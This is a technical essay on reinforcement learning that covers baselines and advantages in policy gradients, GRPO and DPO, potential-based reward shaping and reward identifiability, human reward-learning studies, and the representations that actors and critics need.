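Their explanation is that the state value makes the updates less aggressive. To measure this, they suppose that the actor samples the same action forever and ask how fast its probability approaches 1. Without a baseline, the action's logit grows by a roughly constant amount with each update, so the total probability of all other actions shrinks exponentially. With the state value as the baseline, the advantage approaches zero, because the expected reward V approaches the reward of the repeated action as the policy concentrates on it. The logit then grows only like the logarithm of the number of updates t, and the total probability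 of all other actions shrinks no faster than 1/t.

If the chance of trying another action shrinks as 1/t, where t is the step number, it is just large enough to guarantee that the actor eventually tries one. Starting from step 2, the probability of having tried nothing else by step N is 1/N, which goes to zero. If the chance shrinks as 1/t² instead, the actor has a 50 percent probability of never trying anything else. Once the actor samples a better action, its expected reward rises above that of the old favorite, which then gets a negative weight.

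The policy can take a long time to settle on the best action. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action was worth about 0.97 and the runner-up about 0.95. The policy started with 88 percent of its probability on the runner-up and took about 8 million updates to escape it. The proofs also assume that the algorithm knows the true state value, and for noisy rewards they use a step size that depends on the true advantage, but a learned critic provides neither quantity exactly.

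Together, these results show that the level of reward relative to the baseline can determine which policy an actor trained on samples ends up with, despite the invariance. But it does so by changing how soon the actor commits, and two runs at the same reward level can end with different policies.

### A fixed baseline for language models

Language-model training allows a direct comparison between a group-mean baseline and a constant one. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.5, using a correctness reward of 1 or 0. Their ablations used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with eight responses per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. They reported a significant drop in performance with the fixed baseline but did not quantify it. Accuracy also declined late in training, and the share of responses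 cut off at the length limit became unstable.

Other parts of GRPO could account for this. Niu and colleagues do not specify whether they kept the division by the group's standard deviation in this test. If they did, a group whose eight answers are all correct would have a weight of 0.5 divided by zero, or by any tiny constant the program adds to prevent an error. Using the group mean as the baseline avoids this problem because the weight is already zero before the division.

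Clipping could also contribute. GRPO stops increasing a token's probability past an upper limit when the weight is positive, and stops decreasing it past a lower limit when the weight is negative. The baseline determines the weight's sign and therefore which limit applies.

The treatment of length seems at least as likely a cause. The objective that Niu and colleagues give divides each response's weight by its number of tokens. Because the length depends on what the model writes, a constant baseline b no longer cancels. It adds −b · ∇E[1/length] to the average update, which favors longer responses when b is positive. For example, if every answer to a hard problem is wrong, a baseline of 0.5 penalizes each token of a 1,000-token answer eight times as heavily as each token of an 8,000-token answer, so the model learns to write longer wrong answers. On problems that the model always solves,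 the update with the same baseline favors shorter answers. This would fit the unstable truncation, although Niu and colleagues did not test it.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a comparison without the division by length. Two versions replaced the group mean with either 0, so that only correct answers affected the update, or 1, so that only wrong answers did. On science questions, both versions reached about the same accuracy as standard GRPO, with either 8 or 1,024 training examples. Baseline invariance predicts this result when batches are large enough for the noise to average out.

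*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found the opposite of Niu and colleagues' result. Over 200 steps with four responses per problem, a 9-billion-parameter model gained 45.4 percentage points on grade-school mathematics with a fixed baseline of 0.5, and 2.9 points with the group mean. The paper attributes the gap to the 69 percent of groups in which every response received the same score, because those groups produce no update under the group mean. But the two versions also differed in scale, since the group-mean weights were divided by the standard deviation and the fixed-baseline weights were +1 and −1.

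For exact on-policy updates without these additions, the group mean only shrinks the average update, by a quarter with four responses and by an eighth with eight. Such a small change in the effective learning rate is unlikely to explain a collapse or a 42-point gap. The experiments are therefore better evidence about sampling noise, normalization and other details of the algorithm than about the average gradient.

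### Bits per episode

So far the question has been how the level of reward affects an update. One can also ask how much information about the reward an update contains at all. If a response passes with probability p, the information in its pass or fail mark is, on average, the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a pass/fail reward is 1 bit when the pass probability p is 0.5 and about 0.29 bits when p is 0.05. At p = 0.05, a pass carries 4.3 bits because it is rare, but 95 percent of responses fail, and each failure carries only 0.07 bits.

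Subtracting a known baseline doesn't change how much reward information an update carries. With a baseline of 0.05, the possible weights are +0.95 and −0.05 instead of 1 and 0. They occur with the same probabilities, and anyone who knows the baseline can add it back to recover the reward. Subtracting a group mean can lose information because the mean depends on the rewards. Four pass/fail marks have 16 possible patterns, but only 15 remain after subtracting their mean, since four passes and four failures both become four zeros. At p = 0.5, this reduces the information from 4 bits to 3.875.

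*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues, Thinking Machines, 2025) uses a similar count to argue that policy gradients absorb very little information per episode. The update is a score multiplied by an advantage. Given the current policy and everything learned so far, the sampled response and its score contain no information about the unknown reward function, so that information must come through the advantage. An update therefore carries at most as much information about the reward function as the entropy of the advantage. If the advantage can take B values, the limit is log₂ B bits, however many parameters the model has.

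Supervised training on text provides about 1 bit per token, so an example with thousands of tokens can carry thousands of bits. The contrast with reward feedback is clear when a model must memorize a number between 1 and 1,000. Telling it the number provides about 10 bits, while marking its first guess right or wrong provides about 0.011 bits on average. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs on this kind of memorization task, and the results agree with the predicted gap.

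Thinking Machines tested a consequence of the argument with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. If reinforcement learning supplies few bits, a very small set should be enough. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, which supply at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest set, with 3 million parameters, performed as well as training all the model's weights.

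This result is consistent with the argument but is a weak test of it. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the smallest adapter could hold 6 million bits, nearly 19 times the supposed maximum of 320,000, so it would have had enough room even if each episode had supplied 10 bits. A stricter test would shrink the adapter until its capacity approached 320,000 bits, or compare tasks that supply different amounts of reward information per episode.

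The mathematical bound is correct, but the true figure is often lower. If the pass rate had averaged 5 percent, the 320,000 responses would have supplied at most about 92,000 bits. Repeated answers reduce the figure further, because once the verifier has marked a final answer to a problem as wrong, the same mark on another response with that answer adds no information about the reward, although the program still makes an update from it. Thinking Machines point out that the model learns nothing at a pass rate of zero.

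The figure of about one bit also depends on a single pass/fail reward at the end. A game that gives rewards at every step can supply information at every step. The bound covers only information about the reward function. In an unfamiliar environment, the states the actor visits also contain information about how the environment works, which can enter the update through the score.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why this kind of training works well even though the actor receives so few bits. Part of the answer must be that the bit count measures what the actor learns about the reward, not how much its behavior changes. If a model can already use two methods for a type of problem and only one of them passes, one bit is enough to tell them apart, no matter how many tokens each method takes.

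## Which changes to the reward can an actor not detect?

Subtracting a baseline from the return at one step changes only that step's weight in the actor's update, whereas changing the reward at one step changes the return at that step and every earlier one. The extra 1,000 points on both storeroom parcels therefore left the average update in the storeroom unchanged, but made the update in the hall favor walking to the storeroom much more.

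An engineer could make the 1,000 points undetectable in the hall too, by subtracting 900 points from the reward for the walk. This cancels the bonus, which is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 points from the hall.

| State | Action | Old reward | New reward | Old Q(s,a) | New Q(s,a) | A(s,a), old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | take the letter | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1.6 |
| Hall | walk to the storeroom | 0 | −900 | 7.2 | 7.2 | +1.6 |
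| Storeroom | take the crate | 10 | 1,010 | 10 | 1,010 | +2 |
| Storeroom | take the box | 5 | 1,005 | 5 | 1,005 | −3 |

The storeroom's state value rises from 8 to 1,008. The actor's average update stays the same, although three of the four rewards are very different.

### Potential shaping

The charge for the walk is an instance of a general recipe. Choose any function Φ, called a *potential*, that assigns a number to each state and assigns 0 to states where the episode has ended. Then replace the reward R for going from state s to state s′ by

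R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the warehouse, Φ is −1,000 for the storeroom and 0 for the hall. Ng, Harada and Russell described this *potential shaping* in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. A designer can use it to add extra rewards, such as one for getting closer to a goal, without the risk that the agent learns to collect them and ignore the goal.

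The proof is that the added terms cancel. The first step of an episode adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step's addition is discounted once, so it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at each later step, and the last potential is zero, so the total added to the return is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that potential shaping lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same amount, Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, does not change. Conversely, they prove that if a change to the reward shifts the return of every trajectory from a given state by the same constant, the change must be potential shaping, apart from changes to transitions that can never occur after that state.

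For a method that uses complete returns, training on the shaped reward gives exactly the same updates, sample by sample, as subtracting Φ(s) as a baseline. An engineer can therefore move any baseline that depends only on the state into the reward, by subtracting Φ(s) at each step and adding γΦ(s′) for the state that step leads to. Methods that replace the later part of the return with the critic's prediction also give identical updates if the critic's initial predictions are lower by Φ(s).

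The cancellation holds for every policy. Suppose two actors start with the same weights, and one is trained on the original reward and the other on the shaped reward. If each received the exact average update, they would pass through the same sequence of policies, however long they trained. They can still diverge if they learn from uncorrected off-policy data, or if their updates are sampled and the baseline doesn't shift along with the reward.

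### Every reward with the same advantages

Potential shaping might be only one of many changes that the actor's average update fails to register. To find the rest, suppose that someone knows the policy, the environment and the advantages A(s,a), and wants to list every reward that could have produced them. The list has a simple construction. Pick any function V of the state, with V = 0 where the episode has ended, and set

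r(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where the expectation is over the next state s′.

1. Under this reward, taking action a and then collecting a future worth V(s′) is worth r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], which equals A(s,a) + V(s).
2. Averaging over the policy's actions gives V(s), because the advantages average to zero.
3. So V satisfies the equation that defines the state value under r. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V is the state value, although we picked it arbitrarily.
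4. The action value is then A(s,a) + V(s), and subtracting V(s) returns the advantages we started with.

Every reward on the list thus has the right advantages. The list is also complete, because any reward with these advantages has a state value, and putting that value into the formula recovers the reward. Lowering V by Φ(s) adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward, which is potential shaping.

In the warehouse, choosing 5.6 for the hall and 8 for the storeroom gives the original rewards, and replacing the 8 with 1,008 gives the shaped ones. Choosing zero for both gives rewards equal to the advantages: −1.6 for the letter, +1.6 for the walk, +2 for the crate and −3 for the box. The robot's average reward in each room would then be zero under the current policy, but its actor would learn the same thing at the same rate.

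Specifying the four rewards takes four numbers. The advantages determine only two, since in each state one advantage determines the other. The remaining two are the values of the hall and the storeroom, which can be chosen freely. With n states and k actions in each, the advantages fix n(k − 1) numbers and leave n free. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so by this count the advantages fix almost all of the reward and leave out only one number per state, which measures how good it is to be in that state.

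The advantages are enough to determine which action is better in the long run under the current policy, but determining which has the higher immediate reward can require the missing numbers. In the hall, the immediate reward for the walk minus that for the letter is 3.2 − 0.9 × V(storeroom). If the storeroom's value is 8, the difference is −4 and the letter has the higher immediate reward. If the value is 0, the difference is +3.2 and the walk has the higher immediate reward.

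So far r(s,a) has been an average over next states. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the actor cannot detect changes that leave this average the same. Suppose the storeroom door sticks, and the walk ends in the storeroom with probability 0.8 and in a corridor with probability 0.2. Adding 1 to the reward for reaching the storeroom and subtracting 4 for ending in the corridor changes the average by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Individual returns change, but action values stay the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

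Skalse and Abate prove that the advantages under any policy determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states, so an actor can detect any change that is not a combination of these two. An exogenous reward, one that depends only on things the agent's actions cannot influence, must therefore be such a combination. The connecting formula printed in their proof applies the discount to the current state's potential instead of the next state's, but the proof holds once this is corrected.

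### Why action values reveal more

An action value includes the level of return that the advantage leaves out, and this is enough to recover the average reward of every action. The reward is what remains of Q(s,a) after subtracting the discounted value of what follows:

E[R(s,a,s′)] = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

V(s′) is the policy's average of Q in the next state, so both terms can be computed from Q. In the warehouse, the original action values give a reward of 7.2 − 0.9 × 8 = 0 for the walk, and 4, 10 and 5 for the letter, crate and box. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only reward changes that leave Q the same are those that redistribute reward over next states without changing its expected value. An algorithm that learns Q could therefore distinguish the shaped warehouse from the original, but an actor receiving average updates could not.

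The finished policy can carry less information about the reward than the advantages that trained it. The best policy in the warehouse walks to the storeroom and takes the crate, and it would still be best if the box were worth 9.9 points or −500. Skalse and colleagues show that a policy which takes every optimal action with positive probability determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal in each state. These changes include multiplying all rewards by 2. Doubling the rewards does affect the actor's updates, because it doubles every advantage, but the effect is the same as doubling the learning rate.

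A policy that stays partly random can preserve the gaps between advantages. The *Boltzmann-rational* policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantages are those of the optimal policy and β is a known constant. The ratio of two actions' probabilities therefore determines the difference between their advantages, and Skalse and colleagues find that this policy leaves the reward exactly as ambiguous as the advantages themselves do. The same holds for the policy that maximizes return plus a bonus for randomness. Engineers often add such a bonus when they train actors, which brings the result closer to practice. However, the result describes the ideal end of training, and before that point an actor's probabilities also depend on how long and how quickly it has trained.

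These results assume a fixed environment. Potential shaping remains undetectable if the environment changes, because the cancellation holds along every path, but redistribution does not. If the storeroom door began to stick half the time, the extra point and the 4-point penalty would average −1.5, and the actor's update would change. A different redistribution, −20 for the storeroom and +80 for the corridor, is also undetectable at the old odds but adds an average of 30 points at the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a redistribution can make the average take any value for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. This requires a reward that varies with the next state, since a reward that depends only on the state and the action leaves nothing to redistribute.

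### A constant bonus per step

Whether an actor can detect a constant c added to the reward at every step depends on whether episodes end.

In a task that never ends, a bonus of c at every step adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the return from every state, or 10c when γ = 0.9. Because this amount is always the same, the differences in expected return between actions don't change. The potential that produces this bonus is −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

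Suppose the agent can exit at once for 1 point, or wait one step and then exit for 1 point. Without a bonus, exiting now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9. With c added at every step, exiting now is worth 1 + c. If the agent waits, it collects the bonus twice, so waiting is worth c + 0.9(1 + c) = 0.9 + 1.9c. The gap in favor of exiting now is therefore 0.1 − 0.9c.

| Bonus per step, c | Exit now | Wait, then exit | Gap |
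|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | +0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 | +0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.28 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 |

The preference reverses once c exceeds 1/9. If the agent can wait as many times as it likes, its best choice is to exit immediately when c is below 1/9 and never to exit when c is above it, since waiting forever earns 10c and exiting immediately earns 1 + c.

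The constant bonus is not potential-based shaping because Φ must be zero where the episode ends. For the bonus to cancel, the final step would have to give 10c instead of c, where 10c is the discounted total the agent would have collected by staying forever. Exiting now would then be worth 1 + 10c and waiting 0.9 + 10c, so the gap would again be 0.1. Continuing to give c on every step after the exit has the same effect.

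So an actor can learn from the overall level of reward per step only where its actions affect the number of steps. Designers add a small penalty per step, as in the first row of the table, to make a robot finish sooner, and a positive reward per step to teach a simulated walker to stay upright. The same positive reward would teach a robot with an errand to put off finishing it. For a language model, a bonus per token acts as a bonus for length, because the model decides when to stop.

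### Bonuses that depend only on the prompt

When a whole response counts as one action, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward doesn't change the actor's average update, because there is no earlier action whose reward would need an offsetting deduction.

A reward model (a network trained to score responses) might give 3 points more to every answer to a medical question than to comparable answers to other questions. Four answers that would have scored 1, 0, 0 and 0 then score 4, 3, 3 and 3. With or without the extra points, subtracting the group mean gives +0.75 for the first answer and −0.25 for each of the others. The group mean removes the extra 3 points exactly in every batch, which is a stronger property than invariance on average.

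The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so the actor cannot detect the scale of a prompt's rewards. Scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0 on one prompt produce the same weights as scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 on another, because both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are ten times as large (ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Without the division, the first prompt's update would be ten times as large.

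Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the size of the gradient scales with the spread of rewards on the prompt. The zero update for groups in which every response fails or every response succeeds is the limiting case. Their derivation leaves out clipping and the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, which can still produce an update when the reward does not.

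Such groups are common. With eight independent answers per prompt, a prompt with a pass rate of 10 or 90 percent gives a uniform group 43 percent of the time. At a pass rate of 50 percent, the figure is below 1 percent. Mishra and colleagues consider this a benefit because training automatically concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. The drawback is that the actor gets the same zero update from a group whether every answer fails or every answer succeeds.

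Mixed groups are more informative. If one of eight answers is correct, its weight is +0.875 and the others get −0.125. If seven are correct, each gets +0.125 and the wrong one gets −0.875. Anyone who knows that the rewards are 0 and 1 can work out the pass rate from these weights. But the update may not leave a record of the pass rate in the actor. For a softmax that chooses between one right and one wrong answer, the average gradient on the right answer's logit is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent.

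Mishra and colleagues also argue that the group mean introduces a growing bias when a model acts over several turns and receives a reward at each. At a late turn, the program still subtracts the average total reward from the response's own total. The result is a biased estimate of the advantage, differing from the true value by the rewards already collected, plus the value of the current state, minus the value of the prompt. But all three quantities are fixed before the model chooses its next action, so together they form a baseline, and for on-policy data their average contribution to the update is zero. They do add variance, which may well be reason enough to want a critic in long tasks.

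### The same ambiguity in preference data

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of responses that people have ranked. It needs no separate reward model and no new responses from the model during training. Like subtracting a group mean, DPO leaves undetermined any constant added to the rewards of all responses to the same prompt.

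The method assumes that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x with a probability that depends on the difference between two hidden rewards:

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

A bonus that depends only on x drops out of the difference. It also drops out of the policy that DPO aims for, which maximizes reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model π_ref. That policy is

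π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A prompt-only bonus multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels within each pair, and computing the DPO loss doesn't require it. If β is 0.1 and training has tripled the probability of one response and halved that of another, the first response's implied reward is higher by 0.1 × log 6, or about 0.18. This difference doesn't determine how good either response is.

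DPO resembles policy gradients here but differs in two ways. A verifier's scores contain the level of reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it before the actor's update, whereas rankings of responses to the same prompt never contain it. The cancellation in DPO also happens within each pair, regardless of which model wrote the responses, while a baseline in a policy gradient needs on-policy data or an exact correction to cancel.

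Comparisons between whole episodes that may begin in different states would supply part of the missing information. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who makes such comparisons, with the same formula for how often the person errs. With unlimited data, these comparisons determine the levels of all starting states up to one shared constant. For a language model, raters would have to judge whether a good answer to one prompt beats a mediocre answer to a different one. That is an odd question to ask a rater, and the answers would depend on how people weigh one user's request against another's.

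### A behavioral test in people

The invariance also makes testable predictions about people's choices. Suppose someone learns by trial and error which picture to choose in each of two pairs. The outcome is a win of 1 or nothing in the first pair, and nothing or a loss of 1 in the second.

| Pair | Option | Outcome | Expected value | Advantage under even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A | wins 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
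| Gain | B | wins 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Loss | C | avoids losing 1 with probability 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Loss | D | avoids losing 1 with probability 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

The loss pair is the gain pair with 1 subtracted from every outcome, so the two differ exactly by a bonus that depends only on the prompt. A pure actor that starts with no preferences learns the same average preference for option A over B as for option C over D.

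The experimenter then offers options A and C together for the first time. A learner that has stored expected values should choose A, which is worth a full point more. A pure actor should be indifferent. Between B and C, it should prefer C, which was the better option in its original pair, even though B is worth 0.2 more. Both predictions about the actor assume that each picture carries a single stored preference into the new pairing. A neural network would treat the new pair as an unfamiliar input, and its choice could go either way. Adding a critic does not help much, because it learns values for the original pairs rather than for individual options.

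Gold and colleagues (2012) gave a test of this type to people with schizophrenia to study *negative symptoms*, such as apathy and loss of motivation. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the learning task, which presents four pairs of pictures in mixed order over 160 trials. In two pairs, the correct choice wins money on 90 or 80 percent of trials. In the other two, it avoids a loss at the same rates. A transfer phase then recombines the pictures.

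Patients with severe negative symptoms learned poorly from gains but normally from losses. In the transfer phase, they lacked the usual preference for pictures that had won money over pictures that had only avoided losing it. Gold and colleagues fitted the choices with a mixture of an actor-critic and an algorithm that learns action values. The pattern emerged when the mixture gave less weight to action values and more to the actor.

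A pure actor would also lack the preference. The poor learning from gains is harder to explain with a pure actor, which should on average learn both kinds of pair equally well because their advantages are equal. A simpler explanation, that patients feel wins less strongly, could account for both findings without an actor. If a win of 1 feels like a win of 0.3 to a patient, learning from gains is slower, and the distance between options A and C shrinks from 1 to 0.37. A person who has not learned which picture wins also has little reason to favor it later.

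Studies have not consistently confirmed the link to symptoms. *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy* (Hartmann-Riemer, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2017) tested it in 64 patients and 19 healthy volunteers. The patients learned less well, but the deficit was not related to their apathy. The review *Mechanisms Underlying Motivational Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* accepts that patients seem to put less weight on expected value and rely more on simple associations between stimulus and response, but says that models of this kind capture overall behavior without consistently relating it to negative symptoms. However, preliminary data from the project described in *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* show the same abnormalities in young people at high risk of psychosis, more so when their negative symptoms are worse.

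*Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* lists other possible causes: underestimated rewards, overestimated effort, weak cognitive control, defeatist beliefs and the effects of medication. Patients may also hold accurate values but not act on them. Waltz and Gold (2016), in *Motivational Deficits in Schizophrenia and the Representation of Expected Value*, concede that the many studies of the brain basis of these deficits have produced little agreement. The transfer test shows whether a person's choices reflect expected value, but a failure on it is compatible with most of the listed causes.

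Brain imaging measures the learning signal more directly. Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update*, scanned people who chose between two options and then saw both the outcome they had obtained and the one they had forgone. Activity in the *striatum*, a deep brain structure that receives dopamine and is central to learning from reward, rose with the obtained reward and fell with the forgone one. It did not follow the reward people should have expected. Adding a point to both outcomes leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the signal could train preferences between actions but not a separate value for each.

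*Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017) found a similar result, again with both outcomes shown. Striatal activity contained every component of a prediction error for relative value, each with the right sign. No region appeared to learn the absolute value of each option, even at a very lenient statistical threshold. The paper connects relative-value learning to irrational choices, such as picking option C over option B.

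These findings may not extend to everyday choices, where people rarely learn what the other option would have brought. The studies showed both outcomes side by side, which invites people to compare them. A scan that finds no signal for absolute value may also have missed one, because it measures blood oxygen averaged over very many neurons.

In *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017) used finer-grained scans and a task designed to separate two prediction errors, one for the value of the state, which an actor-critic needs, and one for the value of the chosen action. They found both in the striatum and proposed that an actor-critic and an action-value learner operate side by side. That combination would fit the behavior of healthy volunteers, who tend to prefer option A to option C and so cannot be choosing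 by advantage alone.

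## What must a policy represent about reward?

An actor can treat two states as the same if every action has the same advantage in both. Suppose the warehouse has a second storeroom, where the crate is worth 1,010 points and the box 1,005. Once the robot is inside either room, the crate is worth 5 points more than the box, so the actor could compute identical internal features for the two rooms and still choose correctly in each. A critic needs features that distinguish the rooms, because its predictions for them have to differ by 1,000.

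The same reasoning applies to any state. A policy needs features that distinguish the actions within a state, but not features that only shift the values of all those actions equally. This is the minimum a good policy needs, and a trained network may contain much more.

### Five ways to merge states

The theory of *state abstraction* concerns which states a learner can merge and still act well. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal model of a task with states, actions and rewards. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges earlier proposals into five schemes, each of which merges two states if a certain quantity is the same for both. The table lists the schemes from most detailed to coarsest. Its last two columns give results that the same researchers summarize in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Planning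 here means computing a policy from a known model of the merged states, and Q-learning means estimating action values from experience.

| Quantity that must agree | What the learner may discard | Planning finds the best policy | Q-learning finds the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Details that affect neither | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Differences in dynamics that never change a value | Yes | Yes |
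| Action values under the best policy | Values under worse policies | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | How bad the other actions are | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| Best action | How good the state is | Not always | Not always |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower rungs with a small grid world. The state has a horizontal position X, a vertical position Y, a color and a counter. The agent can move, or it can give up some reward to change the color or the counter. The amount it gives up to change the color depends on the current color, so a learner that preserves all the best policy's action values must keep the color, X and Y. Changing the color never helps, so a learner that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the color as well. The best action itself depends only on X, but planning with X alone gives a policy that is not the best in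 the full grid.

Features sufficient for representing the best policy can be insufficient for finding it, because value-based methods judge an action partly by the value they have stored for the next state. Suppose the warehouse has one storeroom with a crate worth 10 and a box worth 5, and another with a crate worth 2 and a box worth 1. The robot also earns 1 point for walking to the poorer room. The crate is the better choice in both rooms, so the coarsest scheme merges the two rooms.

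A Q-learning robot now has a single estimate, v, for taking the crate. In the hall, it estimates 0.9v for walking to the richer room and 1 + 0.9v for walking to the poorer one, so the poorer room looks better by 1 point whatever v is. The true values from the hall are 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 for the poorer room and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the richer one.

An actor that learns from complete returns avoids this mistake. It never looks up a value for the next room, and once it reliably takes the crate, it receives a return of 9 after one walk and 2.8 after the other. This fits Walsh and colleagues' remark that policy search, the family that includes policy gradients, may still work on the last rung. A critic that cannot distinguish the two rooms is harmless as a baseline, because a baseline need not be accurate, but the mistake comes back if the program uses that critic's prediction in place of the later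 part of the return.

None of the five schemes quite matches what an actor learns from. A sixth could merge states with equal advantages under the best policy. It would be coarser than the third scheme, since equal action values imply equal advantages, and finer than the last, since equal advantages imply the same best action. It would merge the rooms worth 10/5 and 1,010/1,005, but not the rooms worth 10/5 and 2/1, where the crate leads by 5 points in one and 1 point in the other.

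### The assembly line

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use an example to show how much what an actor needs to represent can differ from what a critic needs to represent. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It sees the specifications, all the parts on the line, and which part is up for inspection. A correct decision earns a high reward and a mistake earns a low one. The episode ends when the agent has inspected every part, or earlier if it accepts a defective one.

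They define an optimal representation as one that allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest distinct internal states. The actor needs only two states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. It doesn't need to represent how many parts remain, because the right decision on the current part is the same whether that part is first or last.

The critic needs one internal state for every distinct value. Say a correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The best policy never makes a mistake, so its expected return depends only on how many parts are left. The return is 1 for one part, 1.9 for two and 2.71 for three. A line of 20 parts has 20 values, so the critic needs 20 states. It does not need to represent whether the current part is defective, because the best policy earns the point either way.

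So the critic's minimal features cannot support the best policy. An agent that knows only the number of remaining parts has to treat good and defective ones alike, and its best rule depends on how common defects are. On a line of three, if half the parts are defective, rejecting everything earns 1.36 on average and no other rule does better. If only a fifth are defective, accepting everything is better and earns 1.79. Both returns are well below the best policy's 2.71. Garcin and colleagues say that the agent should reject everything, since rejecting never ends the episode early, but this is true only in the first case.

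The example leads them to expect that a shared representation will generally not be optimal for both networks. This follows from their definition of optimal, which requires the fewest internal states. A shared network with enough capacity could store both the verdict and the count, so both output layers would have the information they need, but a network with little capacity might store the count and lose the verdict.

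There is also a case that value information can harm an actor. The agent trains on a limited set of lines, or *levels*, and must later work on new ones. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much its average return can drop on the full range of levels:

drop ≤ √(2D² · I / |L|)

Here D bounds the spread of possible returns, |L| is the number of training levels, and I is the information that the actor's features carry about which training level the agent is in. Values tend to carry such information, since high values occur only on long lines. An actor that recognizes a level from its length might learn to reject the triangle on that level, a rule that fails elsewhere. The formula gives only an upper bound, so an actor can recognize the level without misusing that information. Some information about the level may also be unavoidable, because if one level has more defective parts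 than another, even the two-state actor is in its "reject" state more often there.

The two internal states are only the network's final decisions. The network still has to compare each part with its specification, and its earlier layers may need many more distinctions to do so. The number of final states measures what the actor has to tell apart, not how hard the computation is.

### Rewards that no action can influence

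In many practical tasks, most of the variation in reward has nothing to do with the agent. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) begins with the example of a mobile phone network in which the agent sets the signal strength at which phones may switch to another frequency band. The reward is minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. That percentage depends heavily on how many people are using their phones, which the agent does not control.

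They split the state into an exogenous part x and the rest, e. The next value of x depends only on its current value, while e can depend on everything, including the action a. They also assume that the reward is a sum, r_exo(x) + r_end(e,x,a), where only the second term, the endogenous reward, can depend on the action. Their decomposition theorem states that the value then splits in the same way:

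V(e,x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e,x)

The first term, V_exo, is the expected total of exogenous rewards, and the second is the value of a smaller task with only the endogenous reward. Any policy that is optimal for the smaller task is also optimal for the full one. The theorem concerns the optimal policy, but the same decomposition holds for every policy because no policy can change V_exo.

The effect on the advantage takes one more step. Write out the action value:

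Q(e,x,a) = r_exo(x) + γE[V_exo(x′)] + r_end(e,x,a) + γE[V_end(e′,x′)]

The first two terms add up to V_exo(x) for every action. Subtracting V(e,x) therefore removes them, and the advantage is the same as in the smaller task. Suppose one setting leaves 30 percent of users with low bandwidth on busy days and 5 percent on quiet days, and another leaves 28 and 3 percent. The critic has to track the 25-point difference between days, while the actor only has to learn that the second setting is better by 2 points.

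The theorem assumes a fixed number of steps. If the agent could end the episode early, exogenous reward could affect which action is best, just as a constant bonus per step can.

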